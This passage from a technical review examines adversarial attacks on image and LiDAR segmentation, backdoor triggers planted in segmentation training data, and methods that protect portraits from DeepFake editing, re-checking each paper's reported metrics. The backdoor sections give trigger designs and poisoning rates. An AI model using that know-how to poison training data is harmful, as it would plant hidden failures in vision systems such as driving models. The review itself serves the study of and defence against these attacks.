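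Natural-looking attacks on camera-image segmentation still seem to be rare. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), a paper on laser scanners, Bouras, Makris and colleagues name only one unrestricted attack of this kind, *AdvSPADE* (2019), which uses an older type of image generator. Their review is incomplete, since it omits FashionAdv, but they found diffusion-based attacks on segmentation only for 3D point clouds.

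### Laser scans made with a diffusion model

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. A range image stores these distances as pixels in a grid, with a row for each vertical angle and a column for each horizontal angle. Bouras and colleagues use grids of 64 by 1,024 pixels. A driver does not look at these images, so input stealth here mainly means resembling real scans.

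Their attack starts from a label map of a real street and uses a diffusion model that generates a matching scan. It doesn't alter a recorded scan. At each guided step, the attack works as follows:

1. Remove some noise from the latent in the usual way, which gives $z'_{t-1}$.
2. Decode this latent into a range image and run a frozen segmentation model on it.
3. Compute the average cross-entropy between the model's output and the label map, over all labelled pixels.
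4. Take the gradient $g_t$ of this loss with respect to the latent, and move the latent in the direction that increases the loss:

$$z_{t-1}=z'_{t-1}+s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}.$$

Dividing the gradient by its length makes every guided step move the latent by exactly $s$, the guidance strength. The guidance starts halfway through the 50 denoising steps, because the segmentation model was trained on clean scans and its gradient is not very useful while the image is mostly noise. Running the process from the same noise without guidance produces an unattacked image for comparison.

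The experiments used CENet as the surrogate and RangeNet++ to test transfer. The baselines were FGSM (the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues) and SegPGD (a version of PGD for segmentation). The table shows how much each attack reduced mean IoU relative to the unattacked generated scans. FRID is a version of FID for range images, and a lower value means the scans are closer to real ones.

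| Attack | Drop on CENet (white-box) | Drop on RangeNet++ (transfer) | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon=0.016$ | 54.3% | 45.9% | 109.8 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon=0.120$ | 63.2% | 77.5% | 207.5 |
| SegPGD, $\varepsilon=0.004$ | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
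| SegPGD, $\varepsilon=0.016$ | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |
| SegPGD, $\varepsilon=0.120$ | 98.0% | 69.9% | 133.4 |

Stronger guidance does more damage and, beyond $s=6$, makes the scans less realistic. Starting the guidance earlier has a similar effect. With $s=6$ and guidance starting a quarter of the way through, the drops grew to 53.6% and 51.2%, but FRID rose to 123.2.

Bouras and colleagues say their attack offers a distinct trade-off between damage and realism. They compare $s=6$ with SegPGD at $\varepsilon=0.004$, which has a similar FRID but transfers much less well. However, SegPGD at $\varepsilon=0.016$ damaged both models more than any guidance strength in the table, and its FRID was almost equal to that of unattacked scans. The SegPGD images they show are grainy, but those use a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.120.

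Guided diffusion looks better in the results for individual classes. On RangeNet++, guided diffusion with $s=6$ reduced the IoU for cars from 68.5% to 31.3%, while SegPGD at $\varepsilon=0.016$ reduced it only to 58.0%. When transferred, SegPGD mostly degraded the segmentation of roads and sidewalks. An attacker who wants an unfamiliar model to miss cars might therefore prefer guided diffusion.

It is unclear how many of these errors are real. The correct labels come from the map used to generate the scan, but guidance also changes the scene's geometry, so a car may vanish from the scan but remain in the labels, like the tiger that became a cat. Bouras and colleagues didn't check this with human judges. Mean IoU was also low without an attack, at 9.19% on CENet and 18.91% on RangeNet++, so a 46.8% drop on CENet is a fall from about 9.2% to 4.9%. They attribute the low starting values to the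 models' training on real scans.

The attack can also target a chosen label. In one scene, an attempt to relabel road as sidewalk changed 35.8% of the road pixels to sidewalk and 13.1% to other labels, while 51.1% stayed road. This is much less control than Chen and colleagues' generator has over camera images.

### Triggers planted during training

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small shape, to some training images and changes their label maps. A model trained on this data behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger, so the attacker needs no gradients once the system is in use.

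Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, used a black line 8 pixels wide to make models label people as palm trees. They poisoned nearly 20% of the training images, and the models then gave the false label to between 77.9% and 83.2% of the "person" pixels, depending on the model. They also used a wall already in the scene as the trigger. This attack leaves every image unchanged, and it still succeeded for 71.9% to 76.1% of the "person" pixels. However, walls are so common that the error might show up in ordinary testing.

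*Poisoning the Pixels* presents BadSeg, which trains a surrogate model and optimises the trigger's shape, size, position, number and opacity. These choices are discrete, so BadSeg temporarily replaces each with a weighted mixture of the options, which has a usable gradient. It also looks for pairs of classes that the surrogate represents similarly, such as car and road.

The trigger that the search found for turning cars into road was a circle an eighth as wide as the car, placed at the car's centre with an opacity of 0.4. With this trigger, the backdoored model labelled 94.3% of the car pixels in BDD100K's street scenes as road. Its mean IoU on clean images was 63.1%, compared with 63.2% for a model without a backdoor. The same method worked for 75.0% of "person" pixels but only 1.4% of "train" pixels, probably because trains are rare in the training data.

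### Why one stealth score is not enough

The table compares three of BadSeg's six attacks with older ones that the BadSeg team re-implemented. All six BadSeg attacks had a PSNR above 35 dB, an SSIM above 0.98 and an LPIPS below 0.02.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBA, Li and colleagues' black line | 10.74 | 0.7332 | 0.2319 |
| OFBA, high-contrast patches | 28.45 | 0.9649 | 0.0278 |
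| IBA, a logo near the object | 24.53 | 0.9871 | 0.0426 |
| BadSeg, road to car | 35.03 | 0.9874 | 0.0167 |
| BadSeg, car to road | 40.44 | 0.9950 | 0.0030 |
| BadSeg, one chosen object | 52.27 | 0.9991 | 0.0008 |

IBA and BadSeg's road-to-car attack have nearly the same SSIM, but their PSNR differs by 10.5 dB, so IBA's mean squared error is about 11 times as large. A small, opaque logo could easily produce this combination. If a logo covers 1% of the frame and changes the pixel values there by a root mean square of 150 on the 0–255 scale, the average SSIM over the frame is about 0.99, even if SSIM is zero inside the logo. The mean squared error is 225, which gives a PSNR of only 24.6 dB, but someone who saw only the SSIM would conclude that the image had barely changed.

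A high PSNR can be just as misleading when the trigger is small. A circle 25 pixels across covers about 0.05% of a 1,280 by 720 pixel BDD100K frame. Changing every value inside it by 100 steps still gives a PSNR of 40.9 dB, higher than for BadSeg's car-to-road attack, even though the circle would be easy to see on a smooth car door. The 52.27 dB for a single object may likewise mean only that fewer pixels changed. *Poisoning the Pixels* describes these images as visually indistinguishable from the originals but includes no human study.

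The comparison with HBA is also doubtful. An 8-pixel line across a frame 720 pixels high covers 1.1% of it, so PSNR can't fall below 19.5 dB even if the line turns white pixels black. A score of 10.74 dB suggests that the re-implementation's trigger changed the image much more than Li and colleagues' trigger did.

None of these scores covers the label maps, which an attacker also has to change. A poisoned training image still shows a car where its label map shows road, so anyone who compares the two can find the error. Poisoning fewer images makes the error less likely to be found, and BadSeg's car-to-road attack still reached 87.9% when only 5% of the training images had triggers.

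Automatic detectors did poorly. STRIP, which checks how stable a model's output is when noise is added to the image, had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.52 against BadSeg's attacks, close to guessing. The team had to adapt STRIP from classification by combining all the pixels' scores into one, which can hide a small altered region, as with Maag and Fischer's averages. Retraining the model on clean data worked better, but using an amount equal to 10% of the data only reduced the car-to-road attack's success rate from 94.3% to 52.9%.

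## Disrupting DeepFakes through colour changes

DeepFake disruption alters a portrait to spoil forgeries made from it, and the alteration has to survive whatever happens to the file after the owner posts it. A website will probably compress the image, and a forger may blur or repair it before editing. The first protective methods, from 2020, added ordinary norm-bounded noise. A 2022 method changes colours instead, and according to the paper that introduced it, these changes survive such processing better.

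### Distorting or nullifying the forgery

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, were responding to DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. They used PGD against similar models, with two alternative goals. Their Distorting Attack pushes the forgery away from what it would have been, as the method of Ruiz and colleagues does. Their Nullifying Attack instead solves

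$$\min_{x'}\ \|G(x')-x\|_2^2,$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $x'$ the altered one and $G$ the forgery model. This makes the model return the photograph unedited, so a forger who asks for blond hair gets back a woman with her own hair colour. Yeh and colleagues suggest nullifying when the correct picture should still circulate, and distorting when people should be able to spot the manipulation. By default, they allowed each pixel value to change by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 steps out of 255, which is large enough to be visible in many photographs.

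Ruiz and colleagues also addressed the problem that the owner of a portrait doesn't know which edit a forger will choose. On GANimation, the model that alters expressions, perturbations computed for the wrong expression disrupted 45.7% of outputs, compared with 68.7% for the right one. Switching to a different expression at every iteration disrupted 75.6%. Summing the losses for all expressions at every iteration was slower and disrupted only 53.8%.

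Their "spread-spectrum" attack applies the same idea to blurring. It uses a different type or strength of blur at each iteration, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which blur the forger will use. A forger can respond by retraining the model on perturbed photographs. On StarGAN, which edits hair colour, gender and age, PGD disrupted every output without these defences, but only 37.2% when the model had been retrained this way and also blurred its inputs, even though the attack took the blur into account.

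### The 0.05 criterion

Ruiz and colleagues counted a output as disrupted using a threshold "$L_2$" distance of 0.05 from the normal forgery. They chose this threshold by looking at StarGAN outputs with increasing damage. The distance is actually a mean squared error, as Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*. The average distance for StarGAN was 1.525, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so they probably run from −1 to 1. On that scale, the threshold corresponds to a root mean square change of 28.5 steps out of 255.

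The criterion doesn't measure whether the forgery looks broken. Brightening every pixel of a believable forgery by 29 steps would count as a disruption. An attack that completely prevents the edit can also count as a failure, because GANimation's ordinary edits changed the photograph by only 0.0215 on average. Returning the photograph untouched would therefore typically give a distance of about 0.02 from the normal forgery.

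### MagDR and repairing the input

A conspicuously broken output tells the forger that something is wrong with the photograph. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *MagDR*, built a repair system around this weakness. It treats the forgery model as the thing to defend, and works as follows:

1. Divide the face into regions such as hair, skin and mouth with a separate segmentation model.
2. Run the forgery model and compare the changes in different regions. If the request was for blond hair but the skin changed more than the hair, the photograph is suspicious.
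3. Process the photograph in several ways, forge each version, and measure how far each result is from the first forgery. If these distances vary a lot, the photograph is again suspicious, because adversarial perturbations tend to be fragile.
4. If either check fails, apply image-restoration steps to each region. Choose the steps and their order by how much they reduce the two signs of damage, then run the checks again.

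The forger doesn't need a clean copy of the photograph because both checks use only the forgery model's outputs. Comparing regions works well when the damage is local, while step 3 also detects damage that covers the whole picture. Together, the checks detected PGD and Carlini–Wagner perturbations with F1 scores (which combine missed detections and false alarms) between 0.92 and 1.00 across three forgery models.

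After repair by MagDR, the forgeries had an average PSNR of 33.5 dB relative to forgeries from unprotected photographs, and an SSIM of 0.88. JPEG compression alone gave 30.1 dB and 0.82, so a forger could undo much of the protection with JPEG and more of it with MagDR. Chen, Xie and colleagues expected protective methods to respond with more "natural" perturbations, meaning that the damage to the output would look less like meaningless patterns. The next method instead made the change to the input more natural.

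### Anti-Forgery step by step

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Forgery*, designed their perturbation to survive MagDR. Zhikai Chen, MagDR's first author, is also listed as an author of this paper. The method changes only the two colour channels of CIELAB, the colour space that separates lightness from colour. It needs a surrogate forgery model $M$ and repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Convert the photograph from RGB to CIELAB, which gives $L$, $a$ and $b$ for every pixel.
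2. Add an offset $\theta_a$ to $a$ and another, $\theta_b$, to $b$. Leave $L$ alone.
3. Convert the result back to RGB, which gives the protected photograph $x'$.
4. Pick an attribute $c$, such as blond hair, and run the surrogate on $x'$. Use a different attribute at each iteration.
5. Compute how the output's distance from the normal forgery depends on each offset, and move the offsets so as to increase it.
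6. Clip every offset to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.

With $D$ for the distance between two outputs and $\tau$ for the step size, steps 5 and 6 are

$$\theta_a\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\theta_a+\tau\,\nabla_{\theta_a}D\big(M(x',c),\,M(x,c)\big),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\Big),$$

and the same for $\theta_b$. In practice, the optimiser Adam scales each step. The method can also pull the output towards a fixed target, such as a black image or random noise.

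ColorFool also shifts $a$ and $b$, but it applies a single shift to each region of a photograph. Anti-Forgery uses the gradient to set a separate offset for each pixel. It does not require neighbouring pixels to change in the same way, and it does not protect the colour of skin. Its only perceptual constraints are the choice of channels and the cap on each offset.

### How large a colour change the bound allows

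Wang, Huang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 and describe $a$ and $b$ as running from −128 to 127. On that scale, shifting both channels of a mid-grey pixel by 0.05 changes no RGB value by more than about 0.12 steps, which an 8-bit file would round to zero. The protected photographs, however, had a mean squared error of 27.9, or a root mean square change of 5.3 steps, so the bound must apply to rescaled channels.

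The paper doesn't specify whether the channels run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1, so a bound of 0.05 could mean about 6.4 CIELAB units or nearly 12.8. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a later method that protects photographs from being turned into videos, also changes CIELAB values and uses the same kind of fractional bound, testing limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

An offset of 6.4 units in each channel can turn a mid-grey pixel with RGB values (128, 128, 128) into a brownish (144, 124, 117), with the same lightness but a colour difference $\Delta E$ of 9.1. Most offsets were evidently smaller. For mid-grey, an RGB change of 5.3 steps corresponds to a colour difference of roughly 4 to 6. As a rule of thumb, differences between 2 and 10 are visible at a glance, so someone comparing the two photographs could probably see this change on an even surface. Fine speckles would be harder to see than an even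 tint of the same strength.

The paper supports its claim of invisibility with pixel scores and example pictures. Protected photographs had an SSIM of 0.953, compared with 0.914 for PGD, while the PSNR was almost the same at 35.6 and 35.3 dB. If SSIM was computed on brightness alone, this perturbation would hardly affect the score. The paper reports neither a colour difference nor LPIPS, and it includes no human ratings of the protected photographs. This is a serious gap for portraits, because the owner might object to small changes in skin colour.

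### Results on CelebA

The experiments used faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. The table gives the share of outputs that met the 0.05 criterion. In every row, the attack had full access to the forgery model.

| Forgery model and processing | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Anti-Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AttGAN | 80.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
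| Fader Network | 89.7% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Identity swap | 5.4% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| StarGAN, JPEG compression | 41.3% | 45.2% | 54.1% |
| StarGAN, JPEG compression, bound of 0.1 | 83.5% | 81.2% | 90.7% |
| StarGAN, strong blur | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| StarGAN, blur, attack prepared for it | 77.9% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

Without processing, the three methods perform almost equally well. Anti-Forgery's small leads over PGD may come from extra computation, since PGD ran for 10 iterations and the other two methods ran for 500.

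All three methods failed against identity swapping, which replaces one person's face with another's and is probably the edit most people think of as a "DeepFake". The low success rate may be partly an artefact of measurement. Anti-Forgery's swapped faces had a PSNR of 17.2 dB relative to normal swaps, close to the 16.0 dB for AttGAN, yet the reported $L_2$ was 0.029 for swapping and 0.103 for AttGAN. A 1.2 dB difference should change the error by a factor of only about 1.3. If the swapping program used pixel values from 0 to 1 and AttGAN used −1 to 1, the same visible damage would give a quarter of the error for swapping, making the 0.05 threshold four times as strict.

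That explanation isn't certain, because the StarGAN figures after compression have a similar mismatch. Anti-Forgery's $L_2$ of 0.058 should correspond to at least 18.4 dB on StarGAN's scale, but the table gives 12.7 dB. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or on a different scale, so the 54.1% success rate deserves some caution too.

The methods differ in how well they withstand compression and blur, but the colour space matters less than other choices. Doubling the bound raised Anti-Forgery's success after compression from 54.1% to 90.7%, but made the change more visible. Including blur in the optimisation raised PGD's success after blur from zero to 77.9%, compared with 5.8% for Anti-Forgery optimised without blur. These comparisons are only rough because the paper doesn't give the JPEG quality or the strength of the blur in the last row.

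### After MagDR

Wang, Huang and colleagues reimplemented MagDR and checked the details with its authors. Input scores compare the protected photograph with the original. Output scores compare the forgery made from the protected photograph with one made from the original, so a lower output PSNR means more damage to the forgery.

| Measure | PGD | PGD after MagDR | Anti-Forgery | Anti-Forgery after MagDR |
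|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input PSNR | 35.3 dB | 35.4 dB | 35.6 dB | 30.7 dB |
| Input SSIM | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Output PSNR | 15.0 dB | 30.8 dB | 13.1 dB | 20.8 dB |
| Output SSIM | 0.604 | 0.892 | 0.522 | 0.819 |
| Output mean squared error | 4,117 | 85 | 6,795 | 1,084 |

MagDR removed about 98% of the squared error that PGD had caused in the output, and about 84% of what Anti-Forgery had caused. This left root mean square changes of 9 steps for PGD and 33 for Anti-Forgery. On StarGAN's scale, the threshold of 0.05 corresponds to 28.5 steps, so the average output after Anti-Forgery would barely count as disrupted and the average output after PGD clearly wouldn't. The paper gives no success rate with these averages and doesn't name the forgery model. It was probably not the StarGAN setup from the main table, where Anti-Forgery's output PSNR was 5.3 dB before any repair.

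Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that MagDR leaves more of their perturbation in the photograph. MagDR also appears to have added changes of its own, since the mean squared error between the protected photograph and the original rose from 28 before the repair to 88 after it. It may have done this because it kept trying stronger restoration steps when the forgery still looked damaged. Some of the damage in the output may come from these changes.

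This still helps the owner of the portrait, because the forgery is worse. But it's weaker evidence that colour perturbations resist removal, since the paper doesn't test a repair method designed for colour changes, which might work much better.

### Why colour changes might last longer

A change that varies slowly across a picture survives blurring better than fine noise does. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of a striped pattern with wavelength $\lambda$ by

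$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}.$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma=3$ pixels reduces a faint pattern of pink and green stripes to 6% of its strength if the pattern repeats every 8 pixels, but only to 95% if it repeats every 60 pixels. JPEG also stores coarse variation more accurately than fine variation. If Anti-Forgery mostly produced broad, gentle tints, we would therefore expect them to survive both blurring and JPEG compression.

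Putting a perturbation in the colour channels doesn't by itself help it survive compression. JPEG usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction and rounds it more coarsely, because people see fine colour detail poorly. Fine colour noise should therefore survive JPEG compression less well than fine brightness noise. The explanation depends on the perturbation being smooth, and Anti-Forgery has no term that makes it smooth.

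Wang, Huang and colleagues describe their changes as "incessant" and those made in RGB as "sparse", but they don't define or measure either property. They also argue that the three RGB channels are strongly correlated, so a natural-looking change has to alter them together, which a shift in $a$ or $b$ does automatically. This might explain why the result looks natural, but not why the changes would survive a blur. Blurring with $\sigma=3$ cut the average output distortion on StarGAN by 99%, from 1.302 to 0.012. If the offsets were mostly broad tints, the blurred photograph would have kept nearly all of them, so the result suggests that most of the effect came from fine detail, as it does with PGD.

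The paper's comparison of colour spaces comes closest to a test of the cause. It gives the average output distortion on StarGAN after processing:

| Processing | RGB | CIELAB | HSV | CMYK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Blur, $\sigma=1$ | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Blur, $\sigma=2$ | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Blur, $\sigma=3$ | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

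CIELAB ranked first in every colour-space comparison. But two of the RGB values, 0.038 after compression and 0.007 after the strongest blur, are identical to PGD's in the main experiment. If the RGB results come from PGD, the comparison changes the optimiser and the number of iterations as well as the colour space. A bound of 0.05 also allows changes of different sizes in different colour spaces. To isolate the cause of CIELAB's advantage, an experiment would have to use the same optimiser throughout, match the visible size of the changes, and vary their smoothness separately.

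Baek and colleagues retested Anti-Forgery and six other protective methods, and their results contradict the claim of robustness. They measured how much of its effect each method kept after JPEG compression, blur and two kinds of noise, averaged over several measures of damage. Anti-Forgery kept a smaller share of its effect than any other method on five of the eight forgery models. On StarGAN, one of those five, it kept 63%, compared with 70% for PGD. It kept nearly all of its effect on two other models, but that effect was small to begin with.

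Their results for individual types of processing are worse for Anti-Forgery. On StarGAN, JPEG compression at quality 70 cut its output error from 1.618 to 0.0016, which is far below the 0.05 threshold and about a thirty-sixth of what Wang, Huang and colleagues had reported. Surprisingly, milder compression at quality 90 left an even smaller error, 0.0012. Different settings may explain some of the disagreement, but a protection that works only with certain settings would be unreliable on a website whose compression the image's owner can't control.

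### Two kinds of detector

Wang, Huang and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify the protected photographs. The detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's internal activations are distributed relative to those of its neighbours. The scores are AUCs, so a lower score means the protected photographs are harder to detect.

| Forgery model | RGB | CIELAB | HSV | CMYK |
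|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 89.51% | 85.43% | 88.52% | 88.73% |
| AttGAN | 91.53% | 84.60% | 82.53% | 89.37% |
| Fader Network | 92.31% | 87.33% | 87.15% | 86.46% |

CIELAB was the hardest to detect only on StarGAN. HSV was harder to detect on AttGAN, and both HSV and CMYK were harder to detect on Fader Network, although the paper claims that CIELAB is stealthier than the other three colour spaces. More importantly, the detector worked well in every case, with an AUC above 82%.

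The other detector, from 2020, identifies DeepFakes, so the owner wants it to succeed. It recognised 70.7% of StarGAN's ordinary forgeries. With Anti-Forgery at a bound of 0.01, this rose to 75.5% after 10 iterations and 87.8% after 100. At a bound of 0.03, the benefit was smaller, with accuracy at 85.5% after 100 iterations and 80.7% after 300. The paper does not report results for the main setting of 0.05 and 500 iterations.

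*DeepFake Disrupter* (2022) reports that forgeries visibly distorted by earlier disruption methods could still fool DeepFake detectors. A platform that relies on automatic screening might therefore let a distorted forgery through, and the disruption would then help only if a person noticed the damage.

### Forgery models the owner didn't choose

All the success rates above assume that the owner computed the perturbation on the same model the forger used. Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested transfer between StarGAN, AttGAN and Fader Network, in all six pairings of surrogate and target. Anti-Forgery's success rate ranged from 7.0% to 35.4%. Carlini–Wagner did slightly better in five of the six pairings, so CIELAB had no clear advantage in this test. By the same criterion, the owner of a protected portrait should expect most forgeries to succeed if they come from a model other than the one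 used to compute the perturbation.

Even full access to a forgery model doesn't guarantee disruption. Baek and colleagues computed Anti-Forgery perturbations directly on each of their eight forgery models. The average output error was 1.618 on StarGAN, 0.805 on the attribute editor StyleCLIP and 0.250 on the face-swapping model pSp-mix. It was below 0.05 on the other five, including 0.019 on the face swapper SimSwap and 0.002 on DiffAE, a diffusion-based attribute editor.

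Cropping could also defeat the protection. Anti-Forgery spreads its changes over the whole photograph, and Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a forger could remove some of them by cropping out the background. They propose confining the perturbation to the face, but that would concentrate the colour changes on skin, where viewers are most likely to notice them.

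## Protecting faces against newer forgery models

StarGAN and most of the other models that Anti-Forgery disrupted are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN turns a photograph into a forgery in one pass, so the photograph's owner can compute the gradient from the output directly back to the photograph. A diffusion model needs many denoising steps, and the photograph can enter at several points.

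### Where the photograph enters

In ordinary editing, an image encoder compresses the photograph into a latent, and the denoiser changes the latent to match a text prompt. Early protective methods attacked one or both of these parts. According to *SRAP* (2026), PhotoGuard has an encoder version and a diffusion version, while AdvDM targets the denoiser's training loss.

Face swapping needs two photographs. The target supplies the scene and the pose, and the source supplies the face. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *NullSwap*, argue that the source needs protection, because that person ends up in the false scene. In many diffusion-based swappers, the source enters through cross-attention,

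$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$ comes from the picture under construction, $K$ and $V$ come from the source photograph, and $d$ is the length of each key. Jeong, In and colleagues (2024), in *FaceShield*, found that protection designed for editing did little here, because it attacks the route that the target takes. Many swappers also use an identity embedding, a list of numbers that a face-recognition network such as ArcFace computes for a face. Two photographs of the same person should have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction.

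If a perturbation shifts this embedding away from the owner's identity, the swapper may produce a clean, convincing picture of a stranger. This protects the owner, even though viewers have no reason to distrust the picture. Pixel errors can miss this kind of success, so it helps to measure identity similarity, the cosine between two face embeddings, where lower means less alike. On the swapper DiffFace, forgeries made from photographs protected by FaceShield differed little from normal forgeries, with a PSNR of 32.1 dB, but their identity similarity to the source was only 0.243, compared with about 0.47 for other protective methods.

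### FaceShield and smoother noise

FaceShield attacks four parts at once. It repeats these steps 30 times:

1. Push the photograph's embedding in CLIP, which many diffusion models use to read images, away from its original value.
2. Disturb the attention in the denoiser's middle layers. Each position in the picture divides its attention among $n$ parts of the source embedding. FaceShield finds the positions that divide it most evenly and pushes them to concentrate on one part. It measures this by the variance of the attention weights, which runs from 0 to $(n-1)/n^2$, or from 0 to 0.1875 with four parts.
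3. Lower the probability that the detector MTCNN finds a face, at several image sizes.
4. Turn the ArcFace embedding away from the original.
5. Combine the gradients into a step of one intensity level per pixel value. Blur the step wherever it changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels. Then split it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and keep only 25 of the 64 frequency components in each block, mostly coarse ones that JPEG stores accurately.
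6. Add the step, and clip the total change to 12 levels out of 255.

The objective contains no visibility score, so the blur and the filter in step 5 serve as the perceptual constraint. On CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, the protected photographs had a PSNR of 32.6 dB, an SSIM of 0.939 and an LPIPS of 0.202. With the same cap, PhotoGuard had a PSNR of 29.9 dB, an SSIM of 0.867 and an LPIPS of 0.552.

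The table gives identity similarity between the source face and the forgery. "Best earlier method" is the lowest score among AdvDM, Mist, PhotoGuard and SDST, all general methods for protecting images from diffusion models.

| Diffusion-based forgery model | Best earlier method | FaceShield | FaceShield after JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffFace | 0.468 | 0.243 | 0.259 |
| DiffSwap | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
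| FaceSwap | 0.230 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.235 | 0.072 | 0.112 |

FaceShield also lowered the score from 0.544 to 0.184 on the GAN-based swapper SimSwap, and from 0.431 to 0.237 on InfoSwap. Removing the identity term raised the score on DiffFace to 0.446 but lowered it on IP-Adapter to 0.040. Covering more models within the same cap therefore seems to weaken protection somewhat against individual ones.

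The attack on the face detector, MTCNN, depends on details that the photograph's owner can't know, such as how the detector resizes images. MTCNN missed the face in 94% of protected photographs when it used its default resizing method, from the software library OpenCV, but in only 11% when it used bilinear resizing from another library, Pillow.

### NullSwap and a learned limit on visibility

NullSwap trains a network that takes in a portrait and returns a protected version. No forgery model takes part in the training. The network has to lower the similarity between the identity embeddings of the two versions, as computed by the face-recognition systems ArcFace and FaceNet. It minimises

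$$\mathcal L=0.08\,\mathcal L_{id}+1.8\,\mathcal L_{MSE}+1.2\,\mathcal L_{LPIPS}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{D}.$$

$\mathcal L_{id}$ combines the similarities from the two systems, with more weight on whichever is improving slowly and less on whichever fluctuates. The next two terms penalise pixel differences and LPIPS distance. $\mathcal L_D$ comes from a second network that learns to tell protected photographs from originals, and this loss falls as that network gets worse at the task. The method does not cap the change to any single pixel.

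On CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256 pixels, portraits protected by NullSwap had a PSNR of 41.3 dB, a root mean square change of about 2 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and an LPIPS of 0.0049. Anti-Forgery scored 38.1 dB and 0.0282 in the same test. The LPIPS comparison favours NullSwap because it was trained on that score.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues then compared the identities in face swaps made from protected and original portraits. Measured with ArcFace, the similarity across five swappers averaged 0.334 for NullSwap and 0.880 for Anti-Forgery. VGGFace, which NullSwap had not trained against, gave NullSwap almost the same average, 0.330. On DiffSwap, the only diffusion-based swapper in the test, NullSwap scored 0.310. But Anti-Forgery, which hardly affected the other four swappers, scored 0.663 there, so some of the difference between DiffSwap's outputs probably comes from its own instability.

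The portraits themselves were less fully protected. The share of portraits matched to the right person, averaged over four face-recognition systems, fell from 88.5% to 56.5%. The paper reports no test after compression or purification.

### DiffusionGuard and noise on the face only

A forger can also leave the face untouched and have a model generate everything around it, for instance a scene in which the person is under arrest. This is called inpainting. The forger supplies a mask that marks what to keep. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, noticed that inpainting models draw the kept face at the very first denoising step, whereas ordinary diffusion models start with coarse outlines. They therefore attack only that step:

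$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255}\ \mathbb E_M\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_T;\,y,T,M,\,x+\delta)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $x_T$ is random noise, $y$ is the prompt, $M$ is the mask, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the denoiser predicts. Making this prediction as large as possible disrupts denoising from the start. The owner doesn't know how the forger will draw the mask, so the method randomly shrinks its own mask at every iteration.

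The perturbation stays inside the mask, which Choi and colleagues count as an advantage in making it less visible. This leaves the background unchanged, but on a portrait it concentrates changes of up to 16 steps on the part viewers look at most.

The DiffusionGuard paper used CLIP to measure how well 2,100 edits by Stable Diffusion Inpainting followed their prompts. When the forger used the mask that DiffusionGuard had prepared for, the score fell from 24.4 to 19.0, compared with 21.2 for PhotoGuard. When the forger used hand-drawn masks, it fell only about half as much, from 24.3 to 21.8. DiffusionGuard with a cap of 6 steps disrupted edits about as much as PhotoGuard with a cap of 16.

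### More protection, more visible change

Huang and Li (2026), in *Beauty and the Beast*, measured the trade-off between a perturbation's strength and its visibility. Their method, FaceDefense, changes the photograph's latent in Stable Diffusion instead of its pixels, alternating between two phases. The first disrupts the identity embedding and the denoiser's predictions, which also distorts the eyes, nose and mouth. The second uses a face editor to make these features look natural again.

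They report how much of the identity similarity between the source and the forgery is lost because of the protection. These are results for CelebA-HQ against the swapper FaceAdapter, all with a latent budget of 75/255:

| Version | Input PSNR | Input LPIPS | Identity similarity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceDefense without the restoring edit | 30.4 dB | 0.072 | 26.7% |
| FaceDefense | 32.4 dB | 0.059 | 24.0% |
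| MyFace, an earlier latent method | 29.3 dB | 0.101 | 19.5% |

The restoring edit removed 38% of the squared error in the photograph and reduced the protection by about a tenth. That is a good trade-off, but even the stronger version lowered identity similarity by only 26.7%. If a normal swap has a similarity of 0.60 to the source, that reduction leaves 0.44.

A larger perturbation budget gives more protection but distorts the face more. With MyFace at 25/255, Huang and Li saw no distortion but very little protection. At 75/255, the protection was much stronger, but the left eye and part of the nose were visibly misshapen. The editor that restores the face works with attributes such as "big nose" and "wearing lipstick", so the result may look natural to a stranger but wrong to its owner.

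### After compression and purification

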